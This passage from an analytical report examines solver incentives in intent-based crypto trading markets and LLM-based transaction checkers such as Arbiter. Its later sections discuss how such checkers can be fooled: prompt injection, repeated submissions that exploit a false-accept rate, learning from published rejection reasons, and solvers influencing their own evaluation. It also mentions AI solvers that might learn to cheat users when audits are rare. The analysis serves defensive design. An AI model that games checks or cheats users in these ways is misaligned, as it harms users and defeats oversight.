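The old cap of about 0.012 ether, or $35, would have covered that margin. The new cap is higher only on trades above roughly $350,000, and the average CoW trade in May was worth about $9,000. CoW DAO had reasonable grounds for the change, since the fixed cap limited rewards on large batches and sometimes let solvers receive more than the protocol earned. But on ordinary orders, the change weakened solvers' incentive to pass everything on to the user.

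CoW DAO's *CIP-85* partly compensates for this by setting aside half of protocol revenue for solvers and distributing whatever the winners' payments leave over. If an auction brings in 0.03 ether, the solvers' half is 0.015. If the winner earns 0.01, the remaining 0.005 goes into a shared pot. At first, CoW divided the pot according to how many executed orders each solver had bid on. Since 30 June 2026, it has instead multiplied the quality of a solver's bids, including losing ones, by the share of its wins that it settled on time. In CoW's example, solvers propose surpluses of 0.1, 0.08, 0.019 and 0.001 ether for one order. The solver that bid 0.08 gets 40% of the credit for bid quality. If it settled 90% of its wins on time, its score is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

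### Races and falling prices

If an order goes to the first solver that meets a fixed minimum, solvers compete on speed and the user gets 0.5174 WETH from whichever is fastest. A falling-price auction adds some price competition, since waiting risks losing the order. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* treats this format as equivalent to a sealed auction in which the winner delivers exactly what it bid. With no bonus for the margin, each solver bids less than its best price:

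$$\tilde{p} = p - \frac{\int_{p^*}^{p} F^{k-1}(x)\,dx}{F^{k-1}(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the best price the solver could offer, $p^*$ is the public market's price, $k$ is the number of solvers, and $F(x)$ is the chance that a given rival's best price is below $x$. If rivals' prices are spread evenly above $p^*$, the solver offers the user a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of its improvement on the public price. For example, if the pools yield 0.518 WETH and a dealer could deliver 0.522, the dealer bids 0.520 against one rival and 0.5216 against nine. In a second-price auction without a cap, it would bid 0.522 in both cases.

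### How much better were the prices?

Bachu, Wan and Moallemi (2024), in *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions*, compared 16,044 swaps between WETH and USDC with what Uniswap's ordinary routing software would have achieved. The swaps took place in November and December 2023 through the websites of Uniswap and 1inch, which send some orders to solvers and others straight to pools. For each swap, the researchers asked the software for a route and simulated it at the end of the same block. They counted gas as part of the price. For a sale of ether, the price was

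$$p = \frac{o}{i + g(b + f)}$$

where $o$ is the dollar tokens received, $i$ the ether sold, $g$ the gas used, and $b$ and $f$ the two parts of the gas price.

Uniswap's users did 4.6 basis points better than the simulation on average, weighted by trade size, and 1inch's users did 4.3 better. Most of the gain came from access to more sources of tokens, though the solver routes used slightly more gas. On a 1,500-dollar order, 4.6 basis points is 69 cents, but results for orders below 25,000 dollars were too noisy to show that small traders gained anything.

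Comparing everyone who used a website was a sensible choice, because each website sends an order to solvers only when it expects them to do better. The benchmark can split a trade across all of Uniswap's pools, which makes it stronger than the single pool used by Yuminaga and colleagues. But it ignores other exchanges and the websites' own fees. A real trade that used a Uniswap pool may also have worsened the price in the simulation that followed. Two of the three researchers work at Uniswap Labs, although they published their code.

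The result is good evidence that solvers improved on a respectable alternative, but it doesn't show how much more they could have delivered. It also covers only falling-price auctions, because Bachu and colleagues left CoW's batches for later work.

Yuminaga and colleagues did include CoW, and the gains they found depended heavily on the token and trade size. On the largest trades between USDC and WETH, CoW delivered over 20 basis points more than the deeper Uniswap pool. For PEPE, a less widely traded token, solvers on all three markets barely improved on Uniswap's older pool, which held most of the available PEPE. CoW also had the least concentrated solver market of the three. Its largest solver handled about 25% of volume, while the top three on 1inch Fusion handled 80%. This fits the idea that competition helps users, but the comparison can't establish it because the three markets differ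 in many other ways.

### Why few solvers enter

According to *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets*, more than 2,000 addresses had filled orders on UniswapX by early 2024, but only 12 did so that January. Its model explains why a market might shrink like this even if nobody shuts competitors out. (Uniswap did restrict who could fill orders, so the model isn't the only explanation.)

Each of $n$ potential solvers has its own setup cost and enters the market if it expects to earn more than that cost. If solvers' best prices follow an exponential distribution, where better prices are steadily rarer, a solver facing $k$ rivals expects to earn an amount proportional to $1/(k+1)$. If they follow a uniform distribution, which has a fixed maximum, the expected amount is proportional to $1/((k+1)(k+2))$.

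We can roughly estimate how many solvers enter the market. If the setup costs of the $n$ potential solvers are spread evenly, the $k$-th cheapest solver has a setup cost of about $k/n$. Solvers stop entering when that cost equals the expected profit. In the exponential case, $k/n \approx 1/k$, so $k$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. In the uniform case, $k/n \approx 1/k^2$, so $k$ is about $\sqrt[3]{n}$. With 100 potential solvers, about 10 enter in the exponential case and 5 in the uniform case.

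More solvers aren't always better for the user in this model. Finding tokens takes effort, and solvers looking for the same scarce token can drive up each other's costs. If $k$ solvers each put in effort $e$ at a cost of $\alpha(k)e^2/2$, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\alpha(k)\,e\,(1 + ek)^2 = 1$$

Extra solvers help the user if $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $k$, but if it grows faster, each solver cuts its effort so much that the user gets a worse price. With $\alpha(k) = k^2$, for example, the user's expected price is about 0.030 with two solvers and 0.006 with ten, on a scale where 1 is the best possible price. A market for a rarely traded token might therefore do better with a few committed solvers.

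Xia and colleagues know of no formal analysis of intent markets besides their own, which covers a single order in a falling-price auction. The solvers in their model don't meet again, so they can't build up a reputation or learn to keep prices up together. The analysis explains why there are few solvers more convincingly than it supports excluding any of them.

### What changed when CoW changed the rewards

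Zhang used the reform of 8 December 2025 as a natural experiment. To measure concentration, the study adds up the squares of the solvers' shares of volume, an index that equals 1 for a monopoly. It then fits a line to the daily values before the reform and another to those after it, and looks for a jump between them:

$$H_t = a + b\,t + D_t\,\big(J + c\,(t - t_0)\big) + \text{noise}$$

$H_t$ is the index on day $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before the reform date $t_0$ and 1 afterwards. The slope is $b$ before the reform and $b + c$ after it, and $J$ measures the jump at the reform date. The average index rose from 0.176 to 0.241, which is roughly equivalent to going from six equal-sized solvers to four. Most of the increase came from one firm, Rizzolver. Without Rizzolver, the estimated jump falls from 0.055 to 0.004.

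The pattern across order sizes is sturdier.

| Order size in dollars | Jump in concentration | Without Rizzolver |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | −0.086 | −0.085 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.052 | −0.055 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | +0.025 | about 0 |
| Over 100,000 | +0.085 | +0.036 |

Solvers' shares became more equal for small orders and less equal for large ones, as Zhang's model predicts. A reward tied to fees is worth most on large orders, which firms with big stocks of tokens can fill most cheaply. Zhang reports a p-value of 0.042 for the steady rise across the four groups. That is the lowest value the test can produce, because four groups can be ranked in only 24 ways. UniswapX also became more concentrated, but its break came 23 days later and involved a different firm.

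Zhang finds no clear change in users' prices after the reform. A weighted comparison built to match CoW's path before the reform suggests that its price improvement rose by 2.8 basis points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 333,264 trades, the study could reliably detect a change of about 7 basis points. A simple comparison with UniswapX suggests a fall of 25 basis points, but Zhang rejects this figure because the two markets were already moving differently before the reform.

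That threshold is larger than the entire benefit that Bachu and colleagues found in other solver markets. If the lower cap led solvers to keep an extra 4 basis points on ordinary orders, users would lose about 880,000 dollars a month at CoW's May volume, but Zhang's study would probably not detect it. The study is also a single-author preprint, although its data and code are public. Its concentration result shows that solvers respond to how the protocol pays them, but its price result rules out only fairly large harm.

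### A related result about block producers

Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, prove an impossibility result that seems to apply here. They study the rules that decide which pending transactions enter a block and what the senders pay. Under ideal rules, users would do best by bidding what inclusion is worth to them, and the block producer would do best by publishing the block the rules prescribe. If the producer can also profit from the transactions themselves, no set of rules that ever charges a fee achieves both.

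A rule that charges no fees may also lead a producer to leave out the user who values inclusion most. Suppose a block has room for one transaction. Alice values inclusion at 100 dollars and Bob at 1 dollar, but the producer can make 2 dollars by trading straight after Bob. The producer includes Bob's transaction because it can't collect a fee from Alice.

The proof concerns the sale of block space and doesn't model solvers. The rules it covers depend only on the bids, not on what the transactions do. CoW's auction scores what the user would receive, so the theorem doesn't imply that such an auction must fail. Bahrani and colleagues list order flow auctions, which include solver markets, among the additions that might help. The result still matters indirectly because a solver's transaction has to pass through a block producer, whose incentives remain even when the solver auction is well designed.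 The block builder reportedly profited from the Aave trade of March 2026, for example.

### Making solvers honour quotes and bids

CoW used to pay solvers a fixed amount for an eligible quote, and some quoted too optimistically. CoW DAO's *CIP-72*, which took effect in August 2025, required the quoting solver to earn this reward by bidding at least as well as its quote in at least one later auction, with a bid that passed a fairness check. A solver that quoted 0.530 WETH when the best route yielded 0.520 could then earn the reward only by offering to lose 0.010 WETH, about 29 dollars. An honest solver could also miss the reward if the market moved, so CoW DAO raised the maximum reward by 15–20% on some blockchains.

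CoW has since replaced this payment with one for accuracy. For each eligible order, the solvers with the five quotes closest to the executed price share a reward, weighted by the inverse square of each quote's error. If the user receives 0.520 WETH, a solver that quoted 0.519 earns a hundred times as much as one that quoted 0.530. But a solver that quotes 0.510 and then wins with 0.510 also has a perfect quote, so the user still needs a rival to bid more to get a better price.

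Penalties for winning an order and not settling it are small. On Ethereum, a solver owes at most 1 basis point of the order's value for most token pairs, and never more than 20 dollars an order. For the instruction in our running example, that is 15 cents. Solver E twice won the 50.4 million dollar Aave order and submitted nothing. Under the current rules, it would have owed at most 40 dollars. It would also have lost some of its share of the pot, since each unsettled win now worsens a solver's record.

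CoW Protocol chose these limits to suit typical price movements, so that solvers would usually settle. Higher penalties would make solvers bid more cautiously, which also costs users money. *Using "Failure Costs" to Guarantee Execution Quality* (2025) proposes a charge closer to the harm a failure causes. A solver that fails would owe the difference between its bid and the lower bid that succeeded, or its whole bid if no solver succeeded. This amount would be scaled by the gas its operation takes. If a solver bid 0.522 WETH and the user ended up with 0.518, the charge before scaling would be 0.004 WETH, or about 12 dollars.

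### The fair-price rule

When competition fails, CoW's main protection is EBBO, its rule that users should do at least as well as they would in major public pools. The benchmark is the best result a trade could get on a fixed list of exchanges, using at most one intermediate token from another fixed list. For Ethereum, *CIP-52* lists Uniswap v2 and v3, SushiSwap, Swapr and Balancer v2, along with eight intermediate tokens.

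*Towards formalizing EBBO rules* gives an example in which a user sells 100 WETH for COW, CoW's own token. One pool holds 100 WETH and a million COW. A longer route exchanges WETH for a token called GNO in a pool of 100 WETH and 1,000 GNO, then GNO for COW in a pool of 1,000 GNO and a million COW. Selling all the WETH through the direct pool gives 500,000 COW, and selling it all through the longer route gives about 333,000. Sending two-thirds through the direct pool and the rest through the longer route gives about 600,000. A solver that delivers 550,000 therefore owes the user 50,000 COW.

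Choosing the moment of comparison is harder, because pools change between the start of the auction and settlement. The first draft of *CIP-52* required a reference route for every block in that period and used the one least favourable to the user. After objections that this was too complicated, the final version lets the accuser pick one moment. The solver can reply once with another moment, and the core team may then compute a new route that nobody can challenge. For example, if the benchmark was 0.519 WETH when the auction began but briefly fell to 0.516, a solver that delivered 0.517 can cite the lower figure and owe nothing. This protects honest solvers from being judged in hindsight, but users may not be compensated for receiving less than the starting benchmark.

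CoW DAO describes monitoring tools that check every settlement and flag suspicious ones. If the core team finds a violation, CoW Protocol's *EBBO violations* sets out what follows:

1. The team calculates the shortfall and asks the solver to repay the user within 72 hours.
2. If the solver pays, the case is closed.
3. If it doesn't, the protocol excludes it, and the team publishes the calculation on the forum.
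4. After another 72 hours, holders of CoW's governance token vote on whether to take the refund from the solver's bond.
5. If they vote no, the solver returns. If they vote yes, it can return once somebody has replenished the bond.

The team can exclude a solver sooner if it fears further damage. There is no minimum amount for a violation, because a threshold would encourage solvers to cheat just below it. Users and others must report a violation within three months.

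Detection has been unreliable. *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* reported that the monitoring of the time missed some violations and raised false alarms when pools moved sharply. Violations mostly occurred when few solvers competed, or when a batch gave one user a large surplus and another a poor price. CoW's auction now discards bids that fail its test of fairness to each order before it picks winners, which should prevent some of these cases. Alerts can also go unread, as they did in the surplus-shifting episode of 2025.

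### When cheating pays

Let $g$ be what a solver gains by cheating, $q$ the chance of detection, $r$ the amount it must repay, and $D$ any further loss, such as a fine or income it misses after exclusion. Its expected profit from cheating is

$$g - q(r + D)$$

If the solver only repays what it gained, then $r = g$ and $D = 0$, and the expected profit is $(1-q)g$. That is positive whenever detection is uncertain. To remove the profit, the further loss must satisfy

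$$D \geq \frac{1-q}{q}\,g$$

Take the earlier case of a solver that delivers a carelessly set minimum of 0.50 WETH and keeps about 58 dollars.

| Chance of detection | Expected profit if it only repays | Further loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 dollars | 6 dollars |
| 50% | 29 dollars | 58 dollars |
| 10% | 52 dollars | 522 dollars |
| 1% | 57 dollars | 5,742 dollars |

CoW's rules set $D$ at zero for a solver that repays promptly. Slashing takes only the amount of the refund, so it doesn't add to $D$. *CIP-52* lets some solvers recover part of their repayment from rebates that the same trade earned on MEV Blocker.

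The repayment can also be smaller than the gain, because the benchmark leaves out many routes. If the benchmark in this example is 0.515 WETH, the solver repays 0.015 WETH and keeps 0.005 WETH, about 14 dollars, even if it is certain to be caught.

So deterrence has to come from somewhere else. Competition helps, because a solver that plans to keep 0.02 WETH has to bid lower and may lose the order. Exclusion could be a much stronger threat. Suppose a solver makes 5,000 dollars a week and expects to continue for a year, so permanent exclusion would cost it 260,000 dollars. A 1% chance of detection would then deter any single cheat worth less than about 2,600 dollars. Exclusion would do little to deter a solver that plans to leave the market or has hardly any business to lose. One participant in the discussion of EBBO reported that about 68% of winning solutions earned less than 0.001 ether,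 roughly 3 dollars, so some solvers may have little future income at stake.

In practice, solvers risk exclusion mainly if they refuse to repay or repeatedly break the rules. CoW DAO reserves the right to penalise "systematic violation", but its rules don't specify how many violations count as systematic or how large the penalty would be. Users can't avoid a dishonest solver themselves, because they don't choose which solver fills their order.

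There are decent reasons for this leniency. Many violations are probably mistakes, and a refund covers the user's loss, at least up to the benchmark. If a false alarm could put an honest firm out of business, fewer firms would enter, and the remaining solvers would face less competition. A sensible compromise would be to ask only for repayment after an isolated error and impose rising penalties when the errors keep favouring the solver.

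When cheating is rarely detected, a learned solver may also encounter so few penalties during training that it overvalues cheating. Its owner would have to correct for this deliberately.

### Barter and GlueX

CoW DAO has taken money from its bonding pool after at least two incidents, and neither involved a solver cheating a user. *CIP-22* (Anna, 2023) describes one of them, which involved the solver Barter. CoW admitted Barter on 27 January 2023, and Barter soon let a contract with a security flaw withdraw tokens from CoW's settlement contract. Barter noticed the flaw and deployed a safer contract, but forgot to cancel the old contract's permission. On 7 February an attacker used that permission to take $166,182.97, a week of the protocol's fees.

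CoW excluded Barter that day, and within hours Barter sent 166,300 USDC to the bonding pool. Anna found gross negligence but no malicious intent. 99.9% of votes supported taking the loss from the pool, and Barter was free to return. Zhang's figures suggest that Barter did well afterwards, since it was a large solver by the time of the December 2025 reform, after which it and other large solvers lost market share.

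In *CIP-55*, Chris and Angelidakis (2024) report a similar failure at GlueX on 7 November 2024. Bots exploited a flawed contract in 67 transactions and took $76,783 in protocol fees, most of it within five minutes. CoW's staff acknowledged the alert after one minute and recovered control after 38 minutes. GlueX repaid everything the next day, and CoW readmitted it before the vote.

Both firms had repaid before the vote, so the slashing only moved money between CoW DAO's own accounts. The bond required $500,000 in USDC and 1.5 million COW, but CoW DAO had helped fund the pool to make it easier for new solvers to join. A solver in that pool doesn't necessarily risk its own money, so the bond offers less protection than its size suggests.

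The cases show that CoW can exclude a solver quickly and that these two firms were willing to pay for their mistakes. They give little evidence about whether slashing deters unfaithfulness to users, because the firms gained nothing and the losses were easy to see. The protocol could find the missing fees in its own accounts, but a user who receives 0.518 WETH instead of 0.520 sees no missing balance. Chris and Angelidakis suggested that CoW consider slashing solvers by more than the damage in future, but the current procedure for EBBO violations still requires only a refund.

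## Can a language model check a transaction against the user's words?

A contract can test only the terms someone has written down for it, and penalties come after the user has lost money. A checker compares the user's words with the proposed transaction before it runs, and blocks it if the two don't match. A good checker would catch an agent that writes a minimum of 0.48 WETH when the user said 0.50, even if no contract has a copy of the user's terms.

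The best-documented checker is Arbiter, which Yao and colleagues presented in February 2026. It combines fixed rules, which compare numbers reliably, with judgments by GPT-4o, since fixed rules can't interpret a sentence. Language models can, but they sometimes get token addresses and decimals wrong.

### How Arbiter checks a trade

Arbiter has a separate list of checks for each protocol it supports. The list for CoW Protocol has 20, of which 16 are fixed rules and 4 are questions for the language model. The running instruction would pass through them roughly like this (the paper gives the full order only for Compound, a lending protocol):

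1. The software extracts the operation, tokens, amounts, deadline and limits from the instruction and the transaction, and converts them to the same units.
2. A first group of checks runs in parallel. Rules test whether the operation is a swap, whether the data is well formed, and whether any address or token appears on a list of sanctioned or fraudulent ones. The language model already has one job here, which is to look for manipulative wording in the instruction.
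3. More rules compare the tokens, amounts, fees, deadline and slippage. A minimum of 0.48 WETH should fail at this point, though the amount rule allows a tolerance whose size the paper doesn't give.
4. The language model judges whether the transaction as a whole matches the instruction, and whether anyone has tampered with its parameters in a way the rules would miss.
5. Arbiter accepts or rejects the transaction and records a short reason for each check that failed.

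Some checks are critical, such as those for the wrong token or a sanctioned address. If one fails, Arbiter rejects the transaction and skips the remaining checks, which saves calls to the model. The model's output cannot reverse a critical failure.

The first step is also a translation, so it can go wrong in the same way. If the software reads "0.50" as "0.05", the rules check the transaction against the wrong number, and a transaction with a minimum of 0.48 passes. The language model might still detect the error in step 4, but the user then depends on the model's arithmetic.

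Arbiter is also a commercial product. According to Kubinec (2026), in *Nava raises $8.3 million in seed funding*, Nava holds a user's funds in escrow and releases them only for transactions that pass the check. Nava's *The Arbiter* adds that users can require several checking services and choose how many must approve. Yao and colleagues all work for Nava, and one of them, Vyas Krishnan, is its chief executive, so the team has a stake in good results. Outsiders could repeat the experiment because the team has published its test set, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

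### A test set built backwards

To measure accuracy, Yao and colleagues built INTENT-TX-18K, a collection of instructions and transactions with known right answers. They started from 6,000 real transactions from June 2025, 2,000 each from CoW, Uniswap and Compound. They rebuilt each one as a proposed transaction and had a language model write the instruction that would have led to it, copying every token and number exactly. A second model call reworded some instructions to sound like, for example, a professional trader or someone with basic English.

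They then created violations by changing one thing at a time, such as swapping a token, skimming the amount, loosening the slippage limit, or introducing a decimal error, an expired deadline or a sanctioned address. This produced about 24,000 candidates. A language model and human annotators removed the ambiguous and repetitive ones, which left 4,500 cases that Arbiter should accept and 13,500 that it should reject.

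| Result | CoW | Uniswap | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Arbiter | 96.20% | 99.85% | 97.38% |
| Accuracy of rules alone | 83.15% | 66.08% | 44.13% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o alone | 61.45% | 69.15% | 64.27% |
| Valid transactions that Arbiter rejected | 9.43% | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| Violations that Arbiter accepted | 2.0% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Violations where it named the right type of fault | 67.7% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
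| Violations where it named the exact fault | 26.9% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Seconds per check | 6.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Arbiter clearly outperforms both alternatives, but they are weak baselines. Three-quarters of the cases are violations, so a program that rejected everything would score about 75% on each protocol, assuming the mix is the same on each. GPT-4o alone scored lower than that on all three protocols. On CoW, it wrongly rejected 71% of the valid orders. Asking it five times and taking a majority vote raised its accuracy on CoW only from 61.45% to 61.70%.

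On CoW, the rules alone caught most violations but rejected almost half of the valid orders. Arbiter cut those false rejections to 9.43%. The language model's judgments may explain the improvement, but the rules-only version also used a simpler program to read the instruction, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

Naming the fault matters because a user who knows, for example, that the deadline is wrong can correct it. Some of the mismatches between Arbiter's labels and the answer key are harmless. In one case, a loan repayment went to an address that imitated the real one. The answer key listed this as manipulation and Arbiter labelled it a wrong contract, but either label would have warned the user.

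Someone about to sign an order can tolerate a delay of five to seven seconds, but that is too slow for checking every bid in CoW's auction, where solvers have roughly two seconds to find a route. Checking with rules alone takes about a millisecond.

Arbiter also needs a fairly capable model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, accuracy on Compound's adversarial cases fell from at least 99% to 49%. The Llama model still reached 88% on mismatched terms and 94% on technical errors. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters scored 98% on the adversarial cases, but took about 41 seconds per check on the team's server, compared with 12 for the Llama model. A user who doesn't want to send trading plans to an outside company would have to accept either lower accuracy on adversarial cases or slower checks.

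### Why the scores probably flatter the checker

One of the test instructions is "I'll deposit 9.000026 USDC today and keep total fees under 0.000325 ETH." A model wrote the instructions from finished transactions, so every term that matters is in the text, usually to the last decimal, and much of the comparison is arithmetic. Few real users talk like this, and they are more likely to ask for "some ether" without mentioning slippage.

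Working backwards also makes the translator's guesses correct by definition. In another example, the user says "today" and the transaction expires one second before midnight UTC, just before 5 p.m. in California. The test can't show that a user in California might have meant to include the evening.

*Intent2Tx*, by Pan and colleagues, has a milder form of the same problem. Its model also worked from finished transactions, but was told to imagine a casual user and given "Swap 100 USDT for some Pepe" as an example. *DeFiFlowBench* is better because its team wrote all 207 requests by hand, leaving some deliberately incomplete. The right response to an incomplete request is to ask for clarification, which Arbiter can't do because it can only accept or reject. DeFiFlowBench's own system, Koan-Safe, asked for clarification in nine of the twelve held-out cases that needed it.

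Koan-Safe uses fixed rules to add missing protections to the finished workflow, such as a limit on how far the trade itself may move the price, rather than to judge it. Each version of the system made 14 to 17 trades that moved the price by more than 5% with this step turned off, and none with it turned on. But the step doesn't change existing values, so it lets through a limit that is far too loose, and it doesn't check whether the trade matches the request.

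The violations in INTENT-TX-18K are artificial, and the team that invented them also wrote the checks, using the same four families of fault for both. It tuned the checks on part of the data, but doesn't give the size of that part or say whether the final scores exclude it. Real failures can be messier than a single changed field. They also include trades that deliver 0.518 WETH when 0.520 was available, which Arbiter can't detect because it compares a transaction with the instruction and not with other routes. It is a test of constraint satisfaction, with some judgment about purpose. (OmniIntent's feasibility checker, by contrast, predicts whether a transaction will succeed.)

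Some answers in the answer key are also questionable. In one case, a user wants to repay exactly 6.287122 USDC with fees below 0.002101 ether, through a private channel and without slippage checks. The transaction repays that amount to the correct contract for an estimated fee of 0.00149 ether. The key lists rejection as the correct response, because the wording suggests an attempt to profit from transaction ordering. But a private channel is a normal defence against sandwich attacks, and repaying a loan in the same token involves no slippage. Other adversarial cases ask for public broadcast, so apparently a request for either channel can be treated as suspicious.

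A checker could get these cases right without looking at the transaction at all, so they inflate the score for detecting adversarial behaviour.

Yao and colleagues also overstate the faults that contracts miss. They list an expired deadline as a possible fault in a transaction that passes every on-chain check, but any contract that checks deadlines would stop that transaction. Their other examples, a minimum of 0.48 WETH and an outdated token address, are better arguments for a checker.

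### What happens when violations are rare

In the test set, three cases out of four are violations. In a working market, almost every order should be fine, and this changes what a rejection means. Let $\pi$ be the share of orders that violate the instruction, $h$ the share of violations that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of valid orders it wrongly rejects. The share of rejections that are correct is

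$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

For CoW, $h$ is 0.98 and $f$ is 0.0943. If one order in 1,000 is a violation, then 100,000 orders include 100 violations, and Arbiter catches 98 of them. It also rejects 9.43% of the 99,900 valid orders, or about 9,400, so only about one in 97 of its rejections is correct.

| Violations among 100,000 CoW orders | Correct rejections | False rejections | Share of rejections that are correct |
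|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 (as in the test set) | 73,500 | 2,358 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 9,336 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 98 | 9,421 | 1.0% |
| 10 | about 10 | 9,429 | 0.1% |

The outcome depends heavily on the protocol. If one transaction in 1,000 were a violation, Uniswap's error rates would produce about 100 correct rejections and 100 false ones. Compound's error rates would produce 97 correct rejections and 440 false ones. These rates come from tidy, complete instructions, and wording alone can change them. When the researchers rephrased Compound instructions without changing any token or number, accuracy ranged from 97% for short commands to 91% for bulleted lists.

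A checker that is usually wrong when it rejects can still be worth using. At one violation in 1,000 on CoW, it breaks even if a violation costs the user about 96 times as much as a false rejection. If a false rejection causes a short delay that costs the user 50 cents, the average violation has to cost more than $48 for the checker to be worth using. The change from 0.50 to 0.48 WETH costs about $58, and a worthless token costs the full $1,500.

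The calculation looks worse if a person has to review each rejection. At 30 seconds each, the 9,519 rejections would take 79 hours, and someone who has just dismissed 96 false alarms may well dismiss the next one without reading it. A sensible design would use the fixed rules to block transactions and the language model only to send the user a question, at least until its false rejections become much rarer.

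Nobody seems to have published the real rate of violations. It is probably very low for orders that a person has filled in on a form, since CoW's contract already requires the solver to meet the signed terms. It could be far higher for agents that build their own transactions, because they sometimes misread what the user wants, so a checker is most useful for those transactions.

### When the solver and the checker make the same mistake

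Suppose an AI solver and its checker each misread one instruction in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both misread the same instruction one time in 10,000. If the checker repeats half of the solver's errors, errors get through on one instruction in 200, 50 times as often.

Language models tend to repeat each other's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

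Choosing a checker from another developer helps somewhat. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how models checked their own answers, answers from related models and answers from unrelated models. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers were more similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from an unrelated checker.

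Even unrelated models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable because an event that surprises one forecaster often surprises them all, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between general language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions. It couldn't establish the cause, but one possible explanation is that the human raters whose marks counted as correct disagreed with each other.

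These experiments used exam questions, forecasts and grading, and an instruction with explicit numbers leaves less room for shared misunderstandings. Shared misunderstandings are probably worst for vague words like "soon" or "low risk", where the user most needs a second opinion. They may also have raised Arbiter's scores, because one model wrote the instructions, another helped filter the cases and GPT-4o judged them.

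Fixed rules are the best way to make a check independent of the solver, because subtracting to confirm that 0.48 is less than 0.50 doesn't rely on training data the two might share. The user is another independent source, and asking them a short question before they sign could settle what "today" means.

### Attempts to mislead the checker

Prompt injection can work on a checker as well as on a trading agent. Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which irrelevant or specially written text changed a model's verdict. The safest response is to give the model only the instruction and the transaction's fields, leaving out text such as the solver's sales pitch or a token's own description.

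If a solver can submit as many different violations as it likes, and each has a 2% chance of acceptance, it has about an even chance of getting at least one accepted in 35 tries. A market can limit the number of attempts or charge for rejected ones, but either measure would also penalise honest solvers when the checker wrongly rejects their transactions.

Kubinec reports that Nava plans to post the reasons for each decision on a blockchain. This would let outsiders look for biased or careless decisions, but it would also show attackers which proposals fail and why. Arbiter scored 99.8% or more on adversarial cases on every protocol, but the researchers fixed those cases in advance, so the scores don't measure how well it handles attackers who learn from rejections.

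### Keeping the solver out of its own evaluation

A solver that explains the trade it proposes is like a paid adviser. Its explanation may contain useful information, such as a warning that a pool is nearly empty, so the checker shouldn't always ignore it. But if the explanation later helps determine whether the solver did well, the solver is partly grading itself.

In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) proposes separating the decision from the evaluation that determines the adviser's pay. The adviser's report may influence the decision, but the evaluation has to use evidence the adviser didn't write. For a swap, this could be the amount delivered and a fresh simulation of the alternative routes. Two separate calls to a language model aren't enough if the second one receives the report or a summary of it.

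In practice some influence will leak through. Della Penna proves that honest reporting remains the best strategy if

$$m > D + 2L\varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is how much more the adviser earns from an honest report than from a misleading one under an evaluation it can't influence. $D$ is what the adviser could gain from the decision itself, $L$ is the range of possible payments, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the evaluation's probabilities that leakage can cause. The factor of 2 covers two problems of equal size, since the adviser can shift the evaluation and can also cater to a bias the evaluator already has.

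Suppose a solver's pay ranges from 0 to 10 dollars, honesty earns it at least 4 dollars more, and getting a bad trade approved is worth 2 dollars. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3 dollars, so honesty is more profitable. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the right-hand side is 7 dollars, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to be more profitable. Multiplying the payments by ten doesn't help, because honesty then earns at least 40 dollars more but the right-hand side rises to 52. Higher pay can outweigh the solver's interest in the trade, but it can't compensate for an evaluator that is too easy to influence. Random audits with outside evidence can correct that problem, since they reduce $\varepsilon$ in proportion to how often they happen.

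Nobody has tested this theory on solvers. $\varepsilon$ would be hard to measure for a language model, and Della Penna argues that outside testing can't certify a small value when the possible verdicts are rich enough. The designer has to build the limit into the system.

### Auditing the solver's reasons

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a way to make a solver's reasons easier to test. An agent proposing an action attaches a few claims in a fixed format, along with a short explanation. The reviewer relies on the claims and checks some of them at random. A solver handling the running instruction might claim that the trade delivers at least 0.5174 WETH and that no listed pool offered more. The reviewer could test both of these claims, but could not test a claim that the user is in no hurry.

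In one simulation, a trader and a risk manager both used GPT-4.1. Many of the trader's proposals were within the risk limits but close to them. Without claims, the cautious risk manager approved at most 9% of these. With claims, it approved about 96% or more, and around 1% or fewer of all approvals broke the rules.

Bańka and Chudziak attribute the good behaviour partly to the threat of audits, but their results make this doubtful. The trader's incentive to cheat, like a solver's on CoW, depends on the gain, the loss and the chance of detection. In the test with the strongest temptation, the trader gained 2 units from a bad approval if undetected and lost 1 if caught. Ignoring the cost of writing the claims, cheating would stop being profitable only if the chance of detection were at least two-thirds. The risk manager audited only 30% of proposals, so cheating should have been profitable,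 yet just 0.4% of approvals were bad. In the standard setting, approvals were also almost as safe without audits. GPT-4.1 probably just didn't exploit its opportunities to cheat, and a solver trained for profit might.

The experiment therefore supports the fixed format better than it supports the audits. Claims in a fixed format gave the risk manager something to approve, which could reduce a checker's false rejections. The simulation also assumed that every audit finds the truth. An auditor can recompute a minimum output or rerun a search of public pools, but cannot use the ledger to check a solver's claim that a particular model chose the route.

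## What can cryptographic proofs and secure hardware show about a solver?

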